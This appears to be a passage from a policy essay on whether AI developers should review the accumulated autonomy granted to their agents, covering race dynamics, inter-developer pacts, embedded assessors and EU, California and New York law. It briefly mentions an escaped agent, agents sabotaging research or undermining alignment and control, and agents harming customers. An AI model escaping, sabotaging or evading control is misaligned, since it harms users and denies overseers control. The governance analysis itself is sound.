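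The argument can be correct for each developer individually and still lead all of them to a bad result. For example, five companies might have equally capable models, any of which could give a terrorist the same essential help. Suppose the chance of an attack is 2% a year as long as at least one model is available without safeguards. One company adding safeguards would not lower that risk, but all five adding them would eliminate it.

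Most harm from autonomous agents works differently. When an agent wrongly deletes a customer's files, the customer's loss is no smaller because a rival's agent might have done the same. The rival matters only if people switch to it. Suppose a developer withdraws a permission, a share d of the affected work moves to a rival, and the rival's agent causes k times as much harm per task. Total harm falls as long as

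d × k < 1

If 40% of the work moves and the rival's agent is twice as harmful, harm falls by 20%, but if 60% moves, harm rises by 20%. These figures are invented, but a developer that cites marginal risk to keep a permission ought to have real estimates of both quantities. For help with weapons, d, the share that moves, may be close to one, because a determined user who meets a refusal will try the next model. For an office agent, most customers probably have reasons to stay, such as the trouble of moving their data.

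Williams and Freund warn that if Anthropic had kept its pledge and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. A product team defending a popular permission would have the same incentive.

### Has a careful developer fallen behind?

In the policy that dropped the pledge, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for. This is a reasonable way to plan, but it means that Anthropic changed its rule based on a forecast, without pointing to any developer whose pause had made the world less safe. The difficulty over the entry-level researcher threshold may also have given it a more immediate reason to rewrite the policy.

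Later events provide some evidence on the other side. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) describes a list Amodei published in October 2026 of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the intervening months it shared them with just a few partners, for defensive security work. Amodei thinks the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also says rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Anthropic accepted these losses, which correspond to s in the model.

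Despite these costs, the company raised more than $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A lone developer can evidently exercise some restraint without crippling its business.

However, it may need a lead to do so. Anthropic had months to spare, which a developer in second place would not have had. A lead can also disappear quickly: by October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The list of costly decisions is also Amodei's own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that they were costly but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. With Mythos, Anthropic also only delayed a release. Removing a permission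 that customers were already using would probably have annoyed them more.

### Who is running the race?

Many critics accept that there is a race but object that the companies citing it are also competing in it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, said both companies were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's own company is winning it.

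The broadest protest came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first", and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. CAIS cited the dropped commitments to pause as one of its grounds, according to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*.

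A long list of signers shows how widely people distrust the company, but not whether they are right. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, because the company announced the February change in a public post and gave its reasons. The charge about the race is more serious, and the two-developer model helps show which parts of it are right.

At h = 4, once both developers are skipping the review, each can truthfully say that it would review if the other did and would only lose by starting alone. Each developer's skipping is also the reason the other skips. The Center for AI Safety's early 2026 newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a similar loop, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. But at h = 1, a developer that blames its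 rival is making an excuse, because it would skip the review even if the rival held one.

The order of events is consistent with such a loop. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026. But three changes at two companies are too few to show that one caused the next. Other retreats may have different causes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) mentions that companies which once broadly prohibited military work now pursue it, and government demand could explain that just as well as competition.

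Amodei had answered a similar charge a month before the statement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had listed nine criticisms of Anthropic, including the February policy change and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded Anthropic could have handled the comment better but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. His main argument was the race to the top described earlier, which he considers "hugely more effective" if the company practising it is at the frontier. In November he added that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. An Anthropic spokesperson answered Coxon's criticism by saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

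This is a fair reason for a safety-minded company to stay near the front, but a weaker reason to be first. It also does not remove the obligation to try to end the race. Nate Soares, one of the signers, makes this point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology if one can do it more safely than others, but he is confident that anyone who tries must do everything possible to change the circumstances. Williams and Freund made a milder criticism in early 2026, writing that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic's own logic calls for more advocacy of regulation than it was then doing. Amodei's later calls for legislation partly meet that objection.

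The reply is also risky to apply to autonomy, because almost any permission improves a product slightly and so slightly helps its developer stay at the frontier. A company that accepted this reason each time would approve all twelve grants in the earlier example. It would be judging the competitive benefit of each grant separately, which is the same mistake that a cumulative review is supposed to prevent when assessing harm.

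### Where autonomy reviews fit

How much competition matters depends on what the developer does with the review. If it only lists and assesses the permissions it has granted, customers have no reason to leave, so s is close to zero and the developer loses little besides c. It can avoid some of h only by refusing or withdrawing permissions, which also exposes it to s.

When agents are sold to customers, much of the harm falls on the customers. That keeps h low unless they leave or sue, so the developer may well be below the threshold at which it would review alone. For agents used inside the company, h is higher, as explained earlier, but s may be higher too. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin said that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Making such agents wait for approval would slow the research that keeps the company ahead. Rivals can also see each other's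 product features but not their internal permissions, so even a developer willing to match a careful rival would have little basis for believing that any rival was being careful.

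## The case for shared commitments between developers

Some developers would review the autonomy they have granted their AI systems if they could trust their rivals to do the same. A pact could create that trust without a regulator. Members would promise one another to hold cumulative autonomy reviews on a common schedule and to publish enough for the others to check that they had done so. The pact would last as long as each member could see the others keeping their promises and had more to lose from its collapse than to gain from skipping a review.

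### How a pact could hold

In the two-developer model, a developer at h = 4 wants to match its rival, so it will review if it has good evidence that the rival does. At h = 1, that evidence is not enough, and the developer will review only if it would lose the rival's cooperation later by skipping now.

Suppose a skipped review comes to light with probability q, and the rival responds by never reviewing again. Suppose also that a developer values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year. In the earlier table, reviewing together costs each developer 2 a year, skipping while the rival reviews costs nothing, and skipping together costs 4. One skipped review therefore saves 2 now, but with probability q it adds 2 to the cost of every later year. Those later costs are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so reviewing pays when

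q > (1 − δ) / δ

A developer with δ = 0.9 will keep its promise if the chance of being caught breaking it is above 11%. With δ = 0.6, the chance has to be above 67%. Checks can therefore be fairly weak for patient companies, but they must be nearly perfect for a company that expects the next year or two to decide the race.

The formula doesn't account for false alarms. If one member wrongly concludes that another has skipped a review, the pact ends needlessly, so the evidence has to be easy to interpret. The threat is also awkward for a company that cares about safety, because carrying it out means dropping its own reviews. Publicizing the skipped review, or excluding the company from shared incident reports, would do less damage but would probably also deter less.

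### Anthropic's three conditional promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

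| Situation | Trigger | What Anthropic promises | Does it require delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes its lead is significant |
| All rivals have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it does |
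| A rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

OpenAI's adjustment clause lets the company lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Anthropic's promises to match its rivals instead oblige it to improve when they are ahead.

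The promise about strong rivals comes closest to a pact, but it does not bind Anthropic if even one competitor is careless or has safety measures that Anthropic cannot assess. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. None of the three promises requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which may well be the most likely case. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments do not cover.

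These triggers concern capable models and catastrophic risks, so a year of new permissions for an office agent would not set them off. The promise about better safeguards is the easiest to apply to autonomy, because it has no capability threshold. If a rival put expiry dates on its research agents' permissions and this reduced the risk of sabotage with little burden, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match it. An autonomy version of the promise about strong rivals might commit a developer to keep its agent's permissions under a cap as long as every competitor with a comparable agent did the same. Its trigger would be easier to judge, since permissions are simpler to compare than arguments about catastrophic risk.

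### Earlier attempts at coordination

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. One developer could use this channel to warn the others that a permission given to an AI system had gone badly wrong, but the agreement doesn't oblige anyone to withhold a product.

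Alaga and Schuett proposed a more demanding scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would all study the capability, add safeguards and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a formal agreement, a single auditor who tests every member's models, or law. Alaga and Schuett thought it promising but saw antitrust law as a serious obstacle.

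No group of developers appears to have adopted the scheme, though something like its notification step happened informally in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of an escaped agent prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Applying the scheme to AI autonomy would be less disruptive than pausing research. If a permission led to a serious incident at one company, all the members would suspend that permission until they understood the cause. But twelve harmless-looking permissions might never produce such an incident, so a pact to limit their accumulation would also need a trigger based on the total.

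The widest agreement came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from several countries, including China, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each framework was to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that point.

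Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had specified the capabilities that would make them pause development, although the Seoul promise not to proceed depends on such a limit.

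*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined pledges that companies made to the US government in 2023. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on securing their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company with good security that it kept secret could also have scored zero.

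Developers probably published frameworks under the Seoul commitments because anyone can notice when one is missing. The quality of those frameworks, which takes expertise and inside knowledge to judge, was poor. A pact on autonomy reviews could easily have the same result, with developers publishing reports on time that set no limits.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) places the essay among a series of appeals by AI researchers and executives for governments and rivals to restrain the whole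 field. Two days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, arguing that China would not join it.

Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei also proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access like that of employees. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and said Anthropic would do it whatever the others did. Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

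The exchange about the pace of AI development gives some support to the idea that developers will match one another without a regulator. Anthropic moved first, and OpenAI followed within hours. But developers can match a promise more easily than a practice, and the programme OpenAI launched in November gave evaluators less access than Altman had pledged.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is closer to a joint agreement. It is a set of voluntary commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). It has four points and focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the signatories agreed to some with a White House task force (Stan 2026, *White House says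 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

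The accord lets each signatory see when another misses a deadline. It could accommodate autonomy reviews if the companies counted permission limits as technical controls, but the commitments with deadlines set no limit on what a model or agent may do.

On 22 November OpenAI's Pachocki asked laboratories to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the limits would stand until developers understood their models much better and had better tools to monitor them. Laboratories would also use common tests and check each other's safety claims. Stanciuc notes that both Altman and Pachocki have said no company should let its safety depend on its rivals' behaviour. OpenAI's adjustment clause fits badly with that principle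 because it allows OpenAI to do this.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that careful laboratories need shared rules so that they don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

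Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman's statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. It also has no timetable. The statement is about capability, so a version for autonomy would have to fill these gaps and measure autonomy instead.

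| Part of the agreement | OpenAI's proposal | What an autonomy version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Perplexity and other measurements | A shared list of permissions, with records of how agents use them |
| Baseline | None given | A date from which every member counts its grants |
| First limit | No number; it should depend on whether people can monitor models | A maximum for the total, or for its growth since the baseline |
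| Proof before the next step | Enough safeguards | A review of all grants together, including incidents |
| Checker | None named | An assessor who can read permission settings and logs |
| Response to a breach | None given | Publicity, loss of shared information or release of the other members |
| Timetable | None given | Fixed review dates |

Developers would argue over the baseline because they would start from different levels. Suppose a shared scale put company A at 100 and company B at 200. If each could grow to 1.5 times its own baseline, A could reach 150 and B could reach 300, so B would benefit from having been more permissive. A common cap of 180 would let A grow by 80% and force B to cut its total by 10%, and B would probably refuse to join on those terms. A future baseline date would also give every company a reason to grant more permissions before it arrived, so a past date would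 be better.

### Antitrust law

An agreement between rivals to withhold something customers want resembles a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, and weigh the benefits of others against the harm to competition. Safety is not a general defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

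Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued over the September exchange. They filed their complaint in California on 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they based their case on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

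That case is about the pace of development, but the argument would apply at least as well to a pact that kept a popular permission off the market. A developer that publicly promises to hold back if its rivals do might also be sued, since the promise could look like an invitation to collude.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could handle safety cooperation or whether agencies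 needed to issue clearer guidance.

No US agency seems to have issued guidance on this kind of agreement, and the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A group of developers could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but a favourable answer would not prevent private lawsuits.

A pact on autonomy reviews can avoid much of this trouble if the members agree on definitions, review dates and what to publish, and each company decides alone which permissions to withdraw. The plaintiffs in California do not object to companies slowing down individually. US law is also fairly tolerant of joint technical standards when the process is open and no group of sellers controls it. An agreed cap would be riskier, and an agreement to remove a named feature riskier still. The legally safest pact would therefore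 bind its members least, but it would still help a developer at h = 4, which lacks only information about its rivals.

### Can outsiders see an honest review?

Checking that a review took place is fairly easy. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but this assessment does not cover the quality of the company's conclusions. To judge whether a review was honest, an outsider has to see roughly what the reviewers saw.

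Embedded assessors, who work inside a company while employed by someone else, are the main attempt at this so far. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and that it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) also notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

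This arrangement showed its value and its limits within weeks, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

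Access also allowed METR to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A summary of an autonomy review could be overconfident in the same way, and only someone who had read both versions would know.

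Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests that any pact on the pace of research would be hard to verify, because the evidence that would reassure rivals could also help them catch up. Information about agents' permissions should be less sensitive, since a rival that learns that Anthropic's agents may merge code without approval learns very little about how to train a better model. An autonomy pact should therefore be easier to verify, at least in principle.

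On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors, both during training and when used inside the company. Apollo also secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce.

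Several researchers told NPR that OpenAI's embedded assessment programme was much less than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the programme exists and thinks the partners are credible, but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's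 pledge.

Gyges (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which is that METR's staff have social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors therefore fails, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

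Gyges is right that METR cannot compel Anthropic to do anything. Under a pact, however, an assessor would not need a regulator's powers, because the other members would impose the penalty and the assessor would only have to inform them. If a developer ended an assessor's access, its rivals would notice immediately and could treat that as a breach. The complaint about independence is harder to answer. A pact could require assessors from more than one organisation and rotate them between companies, but few organisations have the necessary expertise.

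Apollo and Transluce are examining models' behaviour and OpenAI's tests of it, and none of this work checks accumulated permissions. But Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is not enough, because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. This applies to autonomy grants, where nearly everything an assessor needs to see is in those procedures and controls.

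### What an assessor could measure

Perplexity would be a poor measure of accumulated autonomy. In the textbook definition, a model that assigns probability pᵢ to each of N successive pieces of text has a perplexity of

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

which is lower when the model predicts better and can never fall below 1. OpenAI has published a score of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and scores below 0.8 for its latest models, so it must use some other scale. On any scale, the score depends on the model and the text, and permissions do not enter into it. If a company gave the same model all twelve permissions from the earlier example, its perplexity would not change. Perplexity could still be useful as a trigger, because permissions that were acceptable for a weak model may need another review when a stronger one takes over.

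Task length comes somewhat closer to measuring autonomy. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes about half the time, but this is also a measure of capability. How long an agent works unattended in practice, which Anthropic has reported for Claude Code, does reflect how much freedom people give it. But it doesn't account for the stakes, so an agent that spends an hour tidying files would score higher than one that makes a large payment in a second.

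A pact could count actions instead. For each type of action i, let nᵢ be the number that agents take in a week, uᵢ the share they take without human approval, and wᵢ a weight for how much damage a mistake could do. Total autonomy is then

A = Σ nᵢuᵢwᵢ

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 file edits a week, each with a weight of 1, and sends 100 customer emails, each with a weight of 20. In January it does 20% of the edits and none of the emails without approval, so A is 200. By December it does 90% of the edits and half the emails without approval, so A is 900 + 1,000 = 1,900, or 9.5 times the baseline, even if the model hasn't changed.

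Embedded assessors could check the counts and shares against a sample of the company's logs. The figures OpenAI published for Codex show that such data exist.

The weights are a matter of judgement and strongly affect the result. With a weight of 5 for emails, the December total would be 1,150, or 5.75 times the baseline. The index also measures how much agents do without approval, not how much harm results, so an automated reviewer that blocks more mistakes than people do could raise A while making the system safer. Members of a pact would have to agree on the weights in advance and let a developer explain an increase before treating it as a breach.

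## The case for standards and law, and the case against them

Unlike a pact, a law binds developers that would never join or would leave once keeping their promises became burdensome. It also removes the competitive penalty for a developer that would like to review its autonomy grants but fears losing customers. Karpf argues more generally that regulation shapes market incentives, rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others.

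The two-developer model gives an idea of how strong a rule would have to be. Suppose a developer that skips its review can expect to pay F, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If its rival reviews, it does better to review when

h + F > c + g

and if its rival skips, when

h + F > c + s

At h = 1, where neither developer would review voluntarily, these thresholds are F = 2 and F = 4, using the earlier figures. When F is above 4, each developer reviews regardless of what it expects the other to do. When F is between 2 and 4, each reviews only if it expects the other to obey, and an established law makes that expectation more reasonable.

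This assumes that the law requires developers to act on the review as well as conduct it. If they only have to write a report, a developer that withdraws a permission can still lose customers to a rival that writes an equally worrying report and changes nothing.

### What existing law requires

The EU, California and New York already make developers of the most advanced models reassess them repeatedly. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Developers can meet those duties by following a Code of Practice, the relevant text of which is reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but they may choose another way to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had enforcement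 powers since 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 put lighter duties into *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
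|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reassessment | A new report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions; a yearly assessment of the safety framework | A yearly review of the safety framework | A yearly review of the safety framework |
| Reassessment after a change | When the change materially undermines the developer's case that risk is acceptable | When the developer deploys a "substantially modified" model | When the developer deploys a "substantially modified" model |
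| Internal use | Part of the report on each model | A summary of any risk assessment goes to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
| Likely effect of twelve small autonomy grants | A six-monthly report, and perhaps earlier updates | None for products; possibly some mention in the summaries on internal use | None for products; possibly some mention in the summaries on internal use |
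| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### How the EU Code treats small changes

The Code treats a model's "affordances", roughly what its configuration and surroundings let it do, as a source of risk. Its examples include access to tools and the level of human oversight, with "degree of model autonomy" in brackets. Granting a model more autonomy can therefore oblige a developer to update its report. If a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the developer must finish the update before putting the change on the market.

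One small permission would rarely require the developer to update its written justification. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as one for major deployment decisions, such as a significant update to an existing model. Several small permissions together could require an update, because the developer has to compare the present situation with its last written justification, not with the last version of the product. If a 10% rise in expected harm counts as material, every second permission in the earlier example requires an updated justification, or six a year. A developer that assessed each permission separately would make no updates. The wording favours the cumulative approach, but the developer applies the test itself.

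The six-monthly report should catch much of what this test misses. A developer can skip the report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last one. This exception omits the word "materially", so a single new permission seems to rule it out. The developer can also skip the report if it will release a more capable model within a month, but the new model then needs its own report.

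Another exception covers a model that is about as safe as a reference model, which must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. A developer that used one of those older models would have something close to a fixed baseline. But the test for similarity covers capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations, not affordances, so a model with twelve new permissions might count as similar unless the developer had other reasonable grounds to expect materially more risk.

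In each report, the developer must determine whether the total risk is acceptable, even if it has risen only slightly since the last one. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. In these respects the Code is closer to a cumulative autonomy review than anything in American law. Its weakness for this purpose is its scope. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the risks they must always consider are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, so the reports would hardly cover an office agent that sends the wrong invoice to 500 customers.

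A developer could still fit an autonomy review into the Code without new law. It chooses when to run lighter tests between full assessments and may set those points by affordances, such as after every third new permission. It must also list in advance the conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold, and exceeding an autonomy cap could be one of them.

The Code might even spread the practice. Signatories must keep their safety frameworks at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If one company showed that cumulative reviews work, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could argue that other signatories have to match it. That could place some of the same burden on the company's rivals, but only if the AI Office is willing to make the argument.

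### How California and New York treat them

Both states require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Each developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed that much. A new permission usually changes the product around a model, not the model itself, so twelve new permissions would probably not require a report, however large their total effect. The yearly review would not assess that effect either, because it covers the safety framework and not the agents.

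The summaries on internal use come closer to a cumulative review. If a developer gave its research agents a new permission each month and assessed the risk each time, the state could receive summaries of those assessments four times a year. But neither law requires a comparison with a fixed baseline. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments to SB 53 removed the internal assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential. Rivals therefore cannot use them to check on one another, which is what a developer at h = 4 mainly needed.

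The RAISE Act also contains a requirement structured like a sunset clause. No large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years or when the information materially changes. The statement currently covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The legislature could add a list of what the company's AI agents may do without approval.

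The New York law does address autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The threshold is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an agent could do a great deal of ordinary harm and stay far below it.

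The most useful provision may be the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, because it gives a developer's unilateral commitment legal force for as long as the commitment stays in the framework. A developer that added a cumulative review of its internal agents to its framework could face a penalty for skipping the review. It could still amend the framework, but would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

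The penalties are small, however. In the earlier example, with $4 million in lost profit, reviewing left the company $1.5 million worse off. A $1 million fine for skipping the review would not change its decision even if it were certain to be caught. New York's $3 million fine for later violations would change it if the chance of being caught exceeded 50%. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, and at that maximum a chance of about half a percent would be enough. Bad publicity may matter more than any of these fines to a company that sells itself as careful.

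### Technical standards

None of the main technical standards appears to require a review of accumulated autonomy against a fixed baseline. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, includes some of what such a review would need. To be certified, an organisation must repeat its AI risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. The organisation chooses the intervals and decides which changes are significant, and outside auditors check whether it has followed its own plan. Twelve small permissions would come up at the next planned assessment, but the standard doesn't specify whether assessors should compare December's agent with January's or with November's.

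The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends periodic review and lets each organisation decide how often. In early 2026, NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents that mainly covers security, identity and the ability of agents to work together. A cumulative review would be easier if every agent had a verifiable identity and a record of its permissions, but the initiative does not aim to limit the total autonomy agents are given.

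In Europe, work on harmonised standards (technical standards that give a company a presumption of compliance with EU law) has concentrated on the systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An ordinary office agent would usually fall outside that class. The provider of a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it did not foresee in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Changes are therefore compared with a fixed point, the initial assessment. A provider can avoid repeating the assessment by planning all twelve permissions at the start, but then someone has to judge all twelve together, which is much of what a cumulative review is for.

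A new standard could gain legal weight fairly quickly. California and New York require developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, and developers may be able to rely on such standards under the EU Code. If a standards body defined a proper cumulative review, regulators could ask developers why they had not adopted it.

### Proposals for stronger law

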